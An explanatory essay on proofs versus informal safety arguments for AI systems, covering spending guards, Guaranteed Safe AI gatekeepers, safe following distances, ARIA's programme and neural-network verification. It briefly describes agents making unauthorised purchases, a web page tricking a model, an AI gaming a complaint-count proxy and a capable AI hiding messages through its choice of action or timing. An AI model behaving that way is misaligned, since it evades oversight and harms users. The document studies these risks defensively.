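# Formal Proofs and Informal Arguments for the Safety of AI Systems

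## What a proof establishes and what a safety argument establishes

Developers, customers and regulators need grounds for believing that an artificial intelligence (AI) system is safe before they release or accept it. Some of those grounds can come from formal verification, which means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking each step, that a system satisfies a precisely stated property in every case the proof covers. Developers rely on informal arguments for claims that nobody can prove, and support them with tests, experience and expert judgement.

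Proofs about software used to take so much effort that few projects attempted them. AI now writes many of them, and Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, guesses that AI has increased the volume of "formally verified software" by a factor of perhaps a thousand. As he also points out, people mean many different things by that phrase, so anyone who hears it has to ask exactly what was proved, and about what.

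Suppose a person lets an AI agent, a language model that can operate other software, pay bills and buy groceries from a bank account. The person wants assurance that the payment software will never send more than £100 a day and that the agent will not harm its user. A programmer can prove that the payment software obeys the £100 limit, but nobody can prove the absence of harm until somebody has defined harm and described the user's circumstances. *Return of the Theorem* (Meijer, 2026) cites agents that made unauthorised purchases, and proposes blocking each action by an agent until software has formally verified that the action is safe.

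### All cases, or the cases tried

The proof of the £100 limit concerns a short program, the guard, which sits between the language model and the bank. The model can request any payment it likes, but only the guard can release one. The guard keeps a running total of the day's payments, sets it to zero at midnight, and handles each request like this:

```
on a request to pay amount a:
    if a > 0 and total + a ≤ 100:
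        total := total + a
        release(a)
    otherwise:
        block the request
```

The property to prove is that, for every possible sequence of requests, the payments released on any one day add up to at most £100. At midnight the total is zero, which is within the limit. Suppose the total is within the limit when a request arrives. If the guard blocks the request, the total doesn't change. If the guard releases the payment, the new total is total + a, which the line above has just checked is at most 100. So the total stays within the limit after any number of requests. This reasoning doesn't depend on how the language model works, so the limit holds even if a fraudulent web page tricks the model or the model misreads an invoice. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, suggests a similar proof that a smart contract, a self-executing program that handles money,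 imposes a certain maximum liability.

A tester would instead send the guard some requests and watch what happens. There are 10,000 possible payments of up to £100 in whole pence, and so 10^40 possible sequences of ten payments, which means the tester can try only a sample. A test that passes establishes that the guard behaved properly in that case. In the terms Keles borrows from logic, a proof makes a "forall" claim, while testing makes an "exists" claim, typically that a bug exists.

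Extrapolating from samples is reasonable for many physical things but riskier for software. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, compares software to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. The guard would have a similar flaw without the condition a > 0. It would pass every test that used ordinary payments, but a request to pay minus £50 would bring the total down to −50 and let a payment of £150 through afterwards. Anyone attempting the proof would find this flaw, because the total would no longer limit the money that has gone out.

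Unlike proofs, tests run on the real machine and the real systems it interacts with, such as a bank. They can also support an estimate of the failure rate. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) would conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. (The usual 95 per cent bound is looser, about three failures in a million miles.) But the estimate holds only while road conditions stay the same, and it may become wrong if other drivers grow more aggressive around such cars. Estimates from testing are even less reliable when people are looking for failures. The same paper notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release.

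### Specification, proof assistant, kernel and trusted base

A specification is the precise statement of the property to be proved. Slides from the Lean project (2026) describe an AI system that translated zlib, a data compression library, into the Lean language. The system then proved that compressing any data with the translated library, at any compression level, and decompressing it returns exactly the original, provided that the data fits within the permitted output size. This theorem covers infinitely many inputs, but it would also be true of a "compressor" that merely copied its input, since it doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller. (The translated library also passed zlib's test suite, which is evidence of a different kind.) Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, observes that if a specification is logically equivalent to "true", a one-step proof shows that any program satisfies it.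 Keles therefore advises naming the verified properties along with the thing that has them. For example, "verified to release at most £100 per calendar day" names the property that "verified payment agent" leaves out.

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, is software in which people or AI systems write specifications and proofs. The software then checks the proofs mechanically. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that engineers have used such tools to verify cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems, but that even experts found the work slow and easy to get wrong.

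The kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects a proof. Because every proof has to pass it, the rest of the software can be large and faulty without letting a bad proof through. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, is not worried about language models inventing nonsense while writing proofs, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. A kernel is also small enough for other people to reimplement, and Lean has independent kernels written in Rust and in Lean itself, in addition to the original in C++.

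The trusted base is everything that a proof does not cover but that must be correct for the proof to establish its conclusion. For the guard, it includes the kernel, the compiler that turns the guard's text into machine instructions, the operating system and the processor. *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) gives an early list of ways a verified program can still fail. The machine may break, its manual may describe it wrongly, or the compiler or proof checker may contain a mistake.

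### Arguing that the agent will not harm its user

McCarthy, a pioneer of both AI and program verification, also drew a distinction that explains why the two assurances about the payment agent differ so much. He imagined a program that directs aircraft to land. One kind of specification relates the program's inputs to its outputs, such as a requirement that it clear an aircraft to land only after the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program satisfies this is a purely mathematical question. A second kind requires that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on the sensors and radios, on pilots obeying instructions, and on there being no aircraft outside the system. He called the first kind "illocutionary" and the second "perlocutionary", terms from the philosophy of language that distinguish commanding someone to do a thing from getting him to do it. The payment agent's £100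 limit is an illocutionary specification, and "no harm" is a perlocutionary one. Proving that a program meets a perlocutionary specification requires a mathematical theory of the world around the program, and for harm such a theory barely exists. Dalrymple and colleagues, who want developers to give AI systems quantitative guarantees of safety, accept that the requirement never to harm a human needs formal definitions of harm and causation, and that neither is easy to formalise in general.

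A developer can instead offer a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. A safety case for the payment agent might go as follows. The guard provably limits losses to £100 a day. The bank sends the user a message about every payment, as test transactions confirm. Nearly all users in a trial read those messages within a day and could cancel the agent's access. A fraud will therefore seldom cost a user more than £200. Every step after the proof could be false for some user, so the argument is not conclusive. It can still be strong, and a reader can see what would have to go wrong for it to fail.

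Rushby (2010), a specialist in formal verification, judged in *Formalism in Safety Cases* that software could check much of the logic in a safety argument but that some elements would still need people. Nobody knows every hazard covered by the claim "all hazards are adequately handled". People have to judge whether fraud is the right hazard to worry about, and whether the list should also include an agent failing to pay the electricity bill.

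### Where the gap can open

Even if the proof about the guard is correct, the agent may still be unsafe because of an error in the specification, the world model, the trusted base, or the informal step from "the property holds" to "the agent is safe".

A proof can be correct even if the specification doesn't capture what people wanted. The guard's limit applies to each calendar day, so it permits £100 at one minute to midnight and another £100 at one minute past. This would surprise a user who meant the limit to apply to any 24-hour period.

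A proof that a system has some property relies on a world model, which is a mathematical description of the environment in which the system acts. The guard's proof assumes that every payment goes through the guard and that the bank carries out each instruction once. If the agent finds the user's card number in an old email and types it into a web shop, money leaves the account even though the theorem is still true. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) describes an American early-warning system that reported a massive Soviet missile attack because its designers had not foreseen that the rising moon would reflect the radar signals. Officials held back partly because Khrushchev was in New York.

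The best-known modern failures in the trusted base are Spectre and Meltdown, attacks on ordinary processors. Vardi, in *Program Verification*, traces them to the gap between a processor's logical description, which programmers reason about, and its inner workings, which leak information. An attacker who obtained the guard's bank password this way could send payments without the guard. Systems with a track record make it easier to judge how much such gaps matter in practice. Paulson reports that researchers found bugs in the unverified parts of CompCert, a verified C compiler, and takes the evidence to suggest that bugs do not turn up in the verified code.

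The remaining step, from the property to safety, can fail even when the other three are sound. A fraudster who takes £100 every day collects £36,500 in a year without breaking the limit. By correctly enforcing the limit, the guard may also block a user's £900 rent payment and cause her to lose her home.

A similar case came up in an online discussion that the philosopher James Fetzer opened with *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views* (1990). Ralph Johnson, a computer scientist, had heard that patients died because a radiation machine emitted too much power after an operator's typing error. He wrote that he would have put a fixed limit into the one subroutine that turned on the power, so that he could know the program would never command a fatal dose. Nancy Leveson, an expert witness in two lawsuits over the accidents with the machine, the Therac-25, replied that it had in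 fact released the correct radiation, but without the filter that should have reduced the amount reaching the patient. On her account, the patients would have died even with the power within Johnson's limit.

### The dispute over program proofs

That discussion came late in a dispute that began in the 1970s. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which colleagues listen to the proof, referees read it, and other people restate the result and use it. This process exposes mistakes, though sometimes slowly. Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours suffice for any map stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis concluded that proofs about programs cannot give anybody confidence, because they are long and dull and nobody will ever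 read them. They added that nobody had yet verified even one Cobol system that "prints real checks".

Machine checking has greatly weakened the point about readers. Vardi grants that proofs need a social process, but answers that with a tool like Isabelle, people need to scrutinise only the small logical core, which checks the rest. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the AI system Claude produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, far more than anyone will read, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard accepts that they prove the theorem from the axioms of mathematics alone. The 1979 paper had called fully automated verification "out of the question". Leslie Lamport's *Letter to the Editor*, a reply to that paper, credits it with excellent observations but complains that it offered a choice between ignoring verification and having a naive faith in it.

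Another of its observations still holds. People's requirements for a program start out informal and the program is formal, so the step from one to the other is informal at some point, and no kernel can check it. De Millo and colleagues wrote that a programmer who sees the message "VERIFIED" knows that the program is correct in the formal sense but not within what limits it will work. They also feared that belief in a proof would lead designers to remove other protections, and quoted the designers of a programming language who had made no special provision for handling errors because they expected every program in it to be verified. A bank that dropped its payment alerts because the guard had a proof would make the same mistake.

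Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, argued that deduction can establish facts about algorithms, which are logical structures, but cannot guarantee what a running program will do, because a running program causes events in a physical object. He was disputing a famous claim by the computer scientist Tony Hoare that pure deduction from a program's text can reveal all the consequences of executing it. Hoare's sentence included the words "in any given environment", and a reader protested when Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, quoted it without them. The missing words matter because a world model has to supply that environment.

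The logician Barwise thought Fetzer was right about the limit but wrong to despair over it. Theorems are about a mathematical model, and they hold of the real thing to the extent that the model fits. The same is true of the theorems that engineers use for bridges, and computers fit their models better than most things do. Users are harder to model. Barwise wrote that modelling a computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling a person's beliefs and desires. Fetzer later put his view more mildly, saying that proofs give relative and inconclusive evidence about how a program will perform and should be one method among several. Few people who verify programs would object to that. Paulson learned from one of the developers of seL4, a verified kernel (the core of an operating system, unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant), that they still test its speed, its unproved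 assumptions and whether its interface is what they intended. So Fetzer's argument refutes the view that a proof makes testing unnecessary, but it does not refute the conditional claim that if the machine behaves as modelled, the guard releases at most £100 a day.

Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the question to advanced AI in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013). His evidence came from cryptography, where designers advertise "provable security". In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break his encryption system could also factor a certain large number, a task that mathematicians assume, but have not proved, to be hard. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing,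 which Rabin's formal requirements did not cover. A digital signature scheme with a published security proof also turned out to be easy to break, because the four-page proof contained an unnoticed mistake.

Muehlhauser concluded that one can never be certain that a specification captures everything people care about, or that a proof is free of error. A kernel would very probably have rejected the faulty four pages, and machine checking has made errors of that sort rare. The doubt about specifications is as large as it was, and he expected it to be largest for a "friendly" AI, because specifying friendliness involves a good deal of philosophy. He also wrote that an AI which nobody has proved correct "definitely won't work", but he gave no argument for this, and his examples show only that proofs can mislead. In a footnote, he wrote more cautiously that developers may not need to verify a whole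 AI system, and might build only its top layer of control so that proofs can cover it. The payment guard is a layer of that kind, and its proof covers the total but not who receives the money.

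## Stating what "safe" means: specifications and models of the world

Before developers can prove that an AI system is safe, they have to define "safe" in terms that a proof can use. One line of arithmetic can define a spending limit. Defining physical safety also requires a model of the world, and no definition of honesty is generally accepted yet.

### From an intention to a specification

Suppose a user wants her AI assistant to "keep strangers out of my files". The developer has to decide which files she means, who counts as a stranger and what counts as getting in. He might require that, for every request r and every file f in her documents folder, if the system opens f in response to r, then r carries a valid password belonging to somebody on her list. He then looks for cases where this formula doesn't match what she wants. Her backup program has no password, so it couldn't copy her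 files, and he adds a clause to allow it. The formula also allows requests from a thief with a stolen password, and no clause about passwords will keep him out.

Access limits of this kind are still among the easiest safety properties to state, because they involve only events inside the computer. The absence of crashes is easy to state for the same reason. A programmer can say exactly what it means for a program never to divide by zero or read memory outside its own. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest other properties that would not need complex specifications, such as AI chips that work only in one region or stop working after a set time.

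Physical harm happens outside the computer, so a specification that mentions it needs a world model. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding plan of a British research programme, gives a sample specification for an AI controller. In words, it looks like this:

```
P( some person comes to harm when the AI is in control,
   and escapes that harm when the AI does nothing )  <  1/10,000
```

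The comparison runs the world model twice, once with the AI in control and once with a controller that does nothing, with the same chance events in both runs. Some choices in this formula are open to dispute. It tests only whether there is at least one victim, so an accident that kills a thousand people counts no more than one that injures a single person. The baseline is another such choice. If the AI is steering a car on a motorway, a controller that does nothing lets the car run off the road. The formula then does not count harm the AI does to passengers whom the idle controller would also have harmed.

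The formula also leaves "harm" undefined. Dalrymple and colleagues outline a definition based on theories of causation. It gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, and each situation a default utility, meaning how well things would normally go. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than the default and some other action would have led to a better one. If a shopping agent orders a cake with nuts for a user who is allergic to them, it harms her, because an allergic reaction is worse than a normal evening and a different cake would have prevented it. If the agent fails to buy a lottery ticket that would have won, it does no harm, because the user is no worse off than normal, even though a better action was available.

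People can reasonably disagree about the default. For a sick patient, it might be her present condition or the result a competent doctor would have achieved. Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition a starting point, and say that implementing it in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge". In a narrow setting, a developer can avoid the problem by limiting something measurable, like a temperature or a dose, but such proxies tend to fail when a capable system optimises them. For example, if a company measures harm by counting complaints, its AI may lower the count by making it harder to complain.

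Honesty is harder still, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. To verify that a chatbot never lies, a developer would need a reliable way to find out what it believes, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that it is difficult to extract beliefs from a system nobody can interpret. A ban on deception would also have to cover what the listener infers, because a salesman can mislead a customer with true statements alone. A developer could prove that a chatbot quotes only from an approved database, but that is an access limit, and a selection of accurate quotations can still deceive.

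### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, named a family of approaches built on such specifications "Guaranteed Safe AI". Under their Definition 3.1, a Guaranteed Safe AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee, produced jointly by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification must encode how much risk society will accept, ideally after public deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative assurance, such as a proof or a limit on a probability, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.

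An appendix states this mathematically. A policy π is the rule the AI uses to choose its next action, given what it has observed and done so far. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody comes to harm. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range, such as above 0.9999.

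The world model returns a set of distributions because some uncertainties have no known odds. A single distribution can describe a fair die, but nobody knows the odds that a particular pedestrian will step off the kerb. The model can instead include a distribution for each thing the pedestrian might do, and the verifier must then show that the specification holds for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this approach for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can model both accurately and intelligibly.

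The world model may also be wrong, and they show how to discount a guarantee for that. If the model fails with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will do so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For a thousand steps, this bound is 99.9 per cent if the chance of failure is one in a million per step, but only 37 per cent if it is one in a thousand.

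Each of the three components can be more or less rigorous. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges follow their intuitions | Improvised tests |
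| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against scientific models | Plain-language rules that a black-box AI interprets | Standard tests, comparable across systems |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests with randomised details |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they simplify physical law soundly | Logical rules in which neural networks supply some concepts | Automated attacks that use only the system's responses |
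| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts that humans have audited | Automated attacks that also use its internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts | Such sampling, aimed first at likely failures |
| 8 | | | Such sampling, with known coverage after a finite time |
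| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Such a limit, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The columns are separate scales, and a high level in one does not make up for a low level in another. The £100 payment guard has a proof that anyone can read (level 10), but its specification (level 3) leaves out nearly everything else a user might care about. A flawless proof about a black-box simulator covers only what happens in the simulator. Levels can vary within one system, which might model its sensors rigorously and the people around it more loosely.

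Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely. Once it has done so, it gains nothing by going further. Developers often train AI systems to maximise a reward instead, and if that reward is unlimited, the system always has an incentive to find another way of raising it.

### Gatekeepers

Dalrymple's 2024 plan calls for a "gatekeeper", a safeguard between a powerful AI system and the world that lets through only what comes with a valid proof certificate. A certificate is extra information that makes an answer easy to check, even if the answer was hard to find. For example, someone can show that a 300-digit number isn't prime by giving two smaller numbers that multiply to give it. Finding them may take years, but anyone can do the multiplication. Similarly, an untrusted AI system can search for a safety proof, and a small, formally verified checker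 decides whether to accept the result.

In the full workflow, AI systems of roughly human ability help experts write the world model and the specification, and people audit every change. Other AI systems train the controller and search for a proof that, for every starting condition the model allows, the probability of an unsafe course of events is at most p per cent. If the checker accepts the proof, the developer deploys the controller.

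A gatekeeper can also check actions one at a time while the system runs. In a design that Dalrymple describes, a powerful controller proposes each action, and a simpler backup controller has the sole task of bringing the system to a safe state. Before an action goes ahead, the verifier must certify that the backup controller could very likely still recover afterwards. If the verifier cannot certify this, or runs out of time, the backup controller takes over, and the previous check already established that it can recover from the current state. So if the system starts from a recoverable state, each permitted action leads to another one. The same step-by-step reasoning showed that the guard's total never rises above £100. With this design, the developer does not have to prove anything about the billions of numbers inside a neural network.

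The check covers what an action does in the world model, but not why the AI chose it from among several acceptable actions, and a capable system might use that choice to send a hidden message. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) proposes that the AI also prove that its solution is the only correct one. Its only choice would then be whether to give the answer or decline, which conveys one bit of information. One commenter pointed out that the time the AI takes to answer could also carry information. Many practical tasks have more than one good solution, and for these Ammann would accept a limit on how much information the choice can carry.

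### A safe following distance

In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules meant to stop a self-driving car from causing accidents. One of the rules says how far the car must stay behind the car in front:

```
d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + ρa)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)
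```

Here v is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. In the worst case, which the formula describes, the front car suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking the model allows it. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may be accelerating at a, and then brakes at b_min, the weakest braking the model allows it.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds. By then its speed is v + ρa, and the third term is the distance it needs to stop from that speed. The last term is the distance the front car covers while stopping, which gives the rear car more room to stop. Comparing where the two cars stop is enough because, as long as b_max is at least b_min, the gap is smallest either at the beginning or at the end. If the front car brakes more gently than assumed, or the rear car brakes harder, the gap is larger at every moment.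 The theorem is therefore that if the gap exceeds d when the front car starts to brake, and both cars keep within these limits, the rear car will not hit the front one.

For two cars travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 5 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the formula gives 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 metres.

Now suppose that the rear car's brakes are worn and it can slow down at only 2 metres per second squared. The third term rises from 44.1 to 110.25, and the safe distance becomes about 96 metres. If the rear car keeps its old distance of 29 metres and the front car brakes fully, the rear car will hit it at about 16 metres per second, nearly 60 km/h. The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to this car, because it covers only cars that can brake at 5 metres per second squared or more.

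Other assumptions can fail in the same way. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, the last term disappears and the safe distance is 54 metres. Bad conditions do not always call for a longer gap. On ice that limits both cars to braking at 2 m/s², the formula gives only 20.5 metres, since the front car also takes a long time to stop.

A cautious engineer could set b_min to 2 at all times. The guarantee would then hold in more conditions, but the car would leave a 96-metre gap on a dry road, other drivers would keep moving into it, and the car would have to slow down each time to restore it. The car could instead estimate its grip from sensor readings and recalculate d as it drives, but the guarantee would then depend on the estimate. Either way, a gatekeeper can use the formula as a check. If the gap is larger than d, the backup action, braking, would still prevent a collision.

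### The dispute over provably safe systems

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue for relying on proof because no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They want to build larger systems from simple hardware, such as sensors and memory chips, each with a proof that it meets its specification and reveals any tampering. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design and release a virus. The attack could fail at every stage, because processors, DNA-synthesis machines and drones would all require a safety proof before they operated.

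In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro added that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI will find whatever weaknesses the system has. This is a good reason to want proofs, but it isn't evidence that anyone can produce them for drones or viruses, which the critics mostly doubt.

The critic Andrew Dickson points to the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers formally verified its onboard software, but their guarantee did not cover the landing, or even a defective transistor in the computer. He expects guarantees about AI to likewise cover only simplified models of the world. Ammann agrees that they concern a model, but answers that a model can be inexact and still sound. For example, a model may specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, and a proof can rely on that limit if it is correct. The safe following distance for a car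 works the same way, since it needs a lower limit on braking but no prediction of how the driver in front will behave. Its weak point is the assumption that the limit is correct, which engineers and mechanics have to check.

Dickson also accuses the advocates of promising failure rates of zero for complex systems in the physical world. Martinez Suñe replies that a specification can involve probabilities of harm, in which case the guarantee is a known limit on risk. This is a fair defence of Dalrymple and colleagues, whose scheme explicitly allows such limits. It works less well for Tegmark and Omohundro, who write of AI that provably never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons.

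Dickson also objects that a simulation needs detailed data about the state of the world when it begins. He cites a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, which took up 1.4 petabytes. Ammann answers that only exact predictions need complete data, and that engineers can often leave out the fine detail. For example, Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat by three extra springs, and the robot could still win matches against people. She concedes that this shortcut had no certified limit on its error, which a proof would need, and that the approach is poorly suited to chaotic systems, outcomes that depend on what particular individuals do, and chatbots.

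Dalrymple and colleagues respond to doubts about world models with a more general argument. The AI systems people fear most could reliably carry out complicated plans, and if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. But a planner can steer towards situations it can predict, while a guarantee has to cover whatever situations arise. The planner's model might also be one that no human could audit.

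In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, criticized the idea that DNA-synthesis machines should come with proof that their products are safe for humans. He said this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because human bodies contain so much genetic material that scientists do not understand. Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had always meant for a biosafety board, not the machine, to decide which sequences are safe. The board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine can make only those.

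This reply makes the proof feasible by changing the property to be proved to "the machine makes only sequences on the list", an access limit that is easy to state. The board must still judge whether the listed sequences are safe, and researchers who need a new sequence have to wait for the board's approval. The new property is also weaker than the one in the 2023 paper, which described biochemical-design AI that would produce only designs provably safe for humans.

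Ammann defends something closer to the original ambition. She argues that scientists could guarantee that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a whole body. They would model how each protein of the virus interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair lets the virus in, it cannot infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, so it is overcautious in the same way as the 96-metre gap on a dry road. She acknowledges that the larger defence system she would build on it is beyond current capabilities. The test also covers only the dangers on its list. Dickson had already observed that DNA can do harm without being a virus, for instance if somebody inserts it directly into human cells, and nobody can prove mathematically that a list of such routes is complete.

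Hatfield-Dodds's broadest complaint is that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the model matches reality. He would prefer developers to spend their time asking directly what might go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and that developers who build a world model at least write theirs down where others can challenge them. This is a real advantage over a developer's unstated confidence, but a smaller one over the analysis that Hatfield-Dodds recommends, which also produces a list of assumptions.

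In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds objected that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when discussing feasibility, but about the dangers of advanced AI when discussing importance. He called the whole agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the paper was less than a year old and several projects were under way. Hatfield-Dodds also approved of monitoring systems while they run, but thought it would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. This is too strict, because a guarantee of this kind is conditional and a monitor checks whether the condition still holds. The monitor must detect a problem early enough, though. If it detects weak brakes only when a car starts to brake, the car has already lost the 67 metres it needed.

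Dickson also asks how a buyer can know that the machine in front of him is the one the proof describes and not another with a hidden flaw. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system, but accepts that these work only if people can trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

The computer scientist Tom Dietterich holds that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because a proof would require perfect knowledge of what one doesn't know. During an online argument about whether Responsibility-Sensitive Safety proves anything about real cars, he suggested renaming the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means "apart from". The name describes common ground between the field's critics and advocates. Researchers would list their assumptions and measure progress by how far they could shrink the list. For the following distance,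 the list would include the response time, the three rates of acceleration and braking, and accurate sensors. From this list, a reader would know what to ask about a car whose safety is described as "guaranteed".

### ARIA's attempt to build a gatekeeper

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, set out to provide the missing demonstration through a programme called *Safeguarded AI*, which has £59 million in backing according to ARIA's page on it. In 2024, Dalrymple, the programme's first director, planned three strands of work. The first would build tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking certificates, the second would adapt frontier AI models to use those tools, and the third would apply the results to problems such as balancing an electricity grid.

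Dalrymple also had a political aim. If scientists around the world agreed that gatekeepers were workable, governments and companies might agree to use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. He treated this as a problem in game theory: the parties would keep to such an agreement only if the wait was short and the profits in the meantime were high enough. He aimed for a wait of less than fifteen years and more than 5 per cent of the value that unconstrained AI could produce.

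ARIA later cancelled the machine-learning strand, shortly before applications for its main phase were due to close. Dalrymple explained in a November interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought that many of the abilities ARIA had meant to fund would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. This counts against another of Dickson's objections, that AI would become useful to formal verification only when it was too late. However, Dickson had been thinking mainly of world models and had already expected AI to help with proofs. Dalrymple's proposed example for the new phase was a formally verified firewall, which needs little modelling of the physical world.

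Nora Ammann has since become programme director, and version 2.0 of *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), published in May, sets out the revised plan. ARIA had set aside £18 million for adapting AI models, but moved it to the work on tools. It also stopped counting on early agreement about gatekeepers. Ammann writes that timely international consensus has become "less likely", and that the programme will try to make society more resilient instead. She gives no reason for this judgement, and Dalrymple did not discuss it in the November interview. Faster progress in AI may partly explain it, since it leaves less time for a plan that allowed up to fifteen years.

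The applications now begin with cybersecurity, where Ammann can cite a precedent. In HACMS, an American military research programme, verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Programmers already know how to state most of the properties that matter in cybersecurity. Ammann still hopes to reach power grids and medical devices later, with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller much like those in the 2024 plan.

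She expects that as AI takes over writing proofs, most of what people have to trust will be the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of the money therefore goes to tools that help people examine these, for example by showing surprising cases that a draft specification would permit. Ammann also lists Dickson's question about the buyer and the machine among the problems that need further work.

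## Proving properties of a neural network

A gatekeeper checks an AI system's actions and requires no proof about the neural network that chose them. Some researchers instead try to prove properties of the network itself. They have succeeded mainly with networks that label images or read a few sensors, and the properties they prove are much narrower than safety.

A neural network is a long formula. Its first layer takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and computes several sums of them, with each number multiplied by a fixed number called a weight. It then applies a simple function to each sum, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each later layer does the same with the output of the layer before. A reader can see from one line of code why the £100 guard never overspends, but nobody can tell from a network's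 weights, which are set by training, why its output should be acceptable.

### Local robustness

Researchers have put much of their effort into a property called local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x, for a distance ε, if it gives the same label to every input within ε of x:

```
for every x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ ε:   label(x′) = label(x)
```

Many image classifiers are not robust. An attacker can change a picture too slightly for people to notice and still make the network give it a different label. The distance between two pictures may mean the largest change to any one number or the ordinary straight-line distance. A robust network can still be wrong. If it labels a photograph of a lorry "bridge", a proof of robustness shows that it also labels every picture within the chosen distance "bridge".

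An example small enough to work by hand is a network that reads two sensors, x1 and x2, and decides whether a road is clear:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5)
y  = h1 − h2
```

The network outputs "clear" if y is at least −0.2 and "blocked" otherwise. When the sensors read 0.5 and 0.2, h1 is 0.3, h2 is 0.2 and y is 0.1, so the output is "clear". Suppose each reading may be off by up to 0.1. To show that the output stays the same, a verifier has to prove that y ≥ −0.2 for every x1 between 0.4 and 0.6 and every x2 between 0.1 and 0.3.

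### Intervals, lines and branches

The simplest method computes a lower and an upper limit for each value in the network, layer by layer. Here x1 − x2 lies between 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and so does h1. The other sum, x1 + x2 − 0.5, lies between 0 and 0.4, and so does h2. Therefore y is at least 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. This bound is correct but too weak, since the true minimum is −0.1. It is weak because the method combines the smallest h1, which requires x1 to be 0.4, with the largest h2, which requires x1 to be 0.6.

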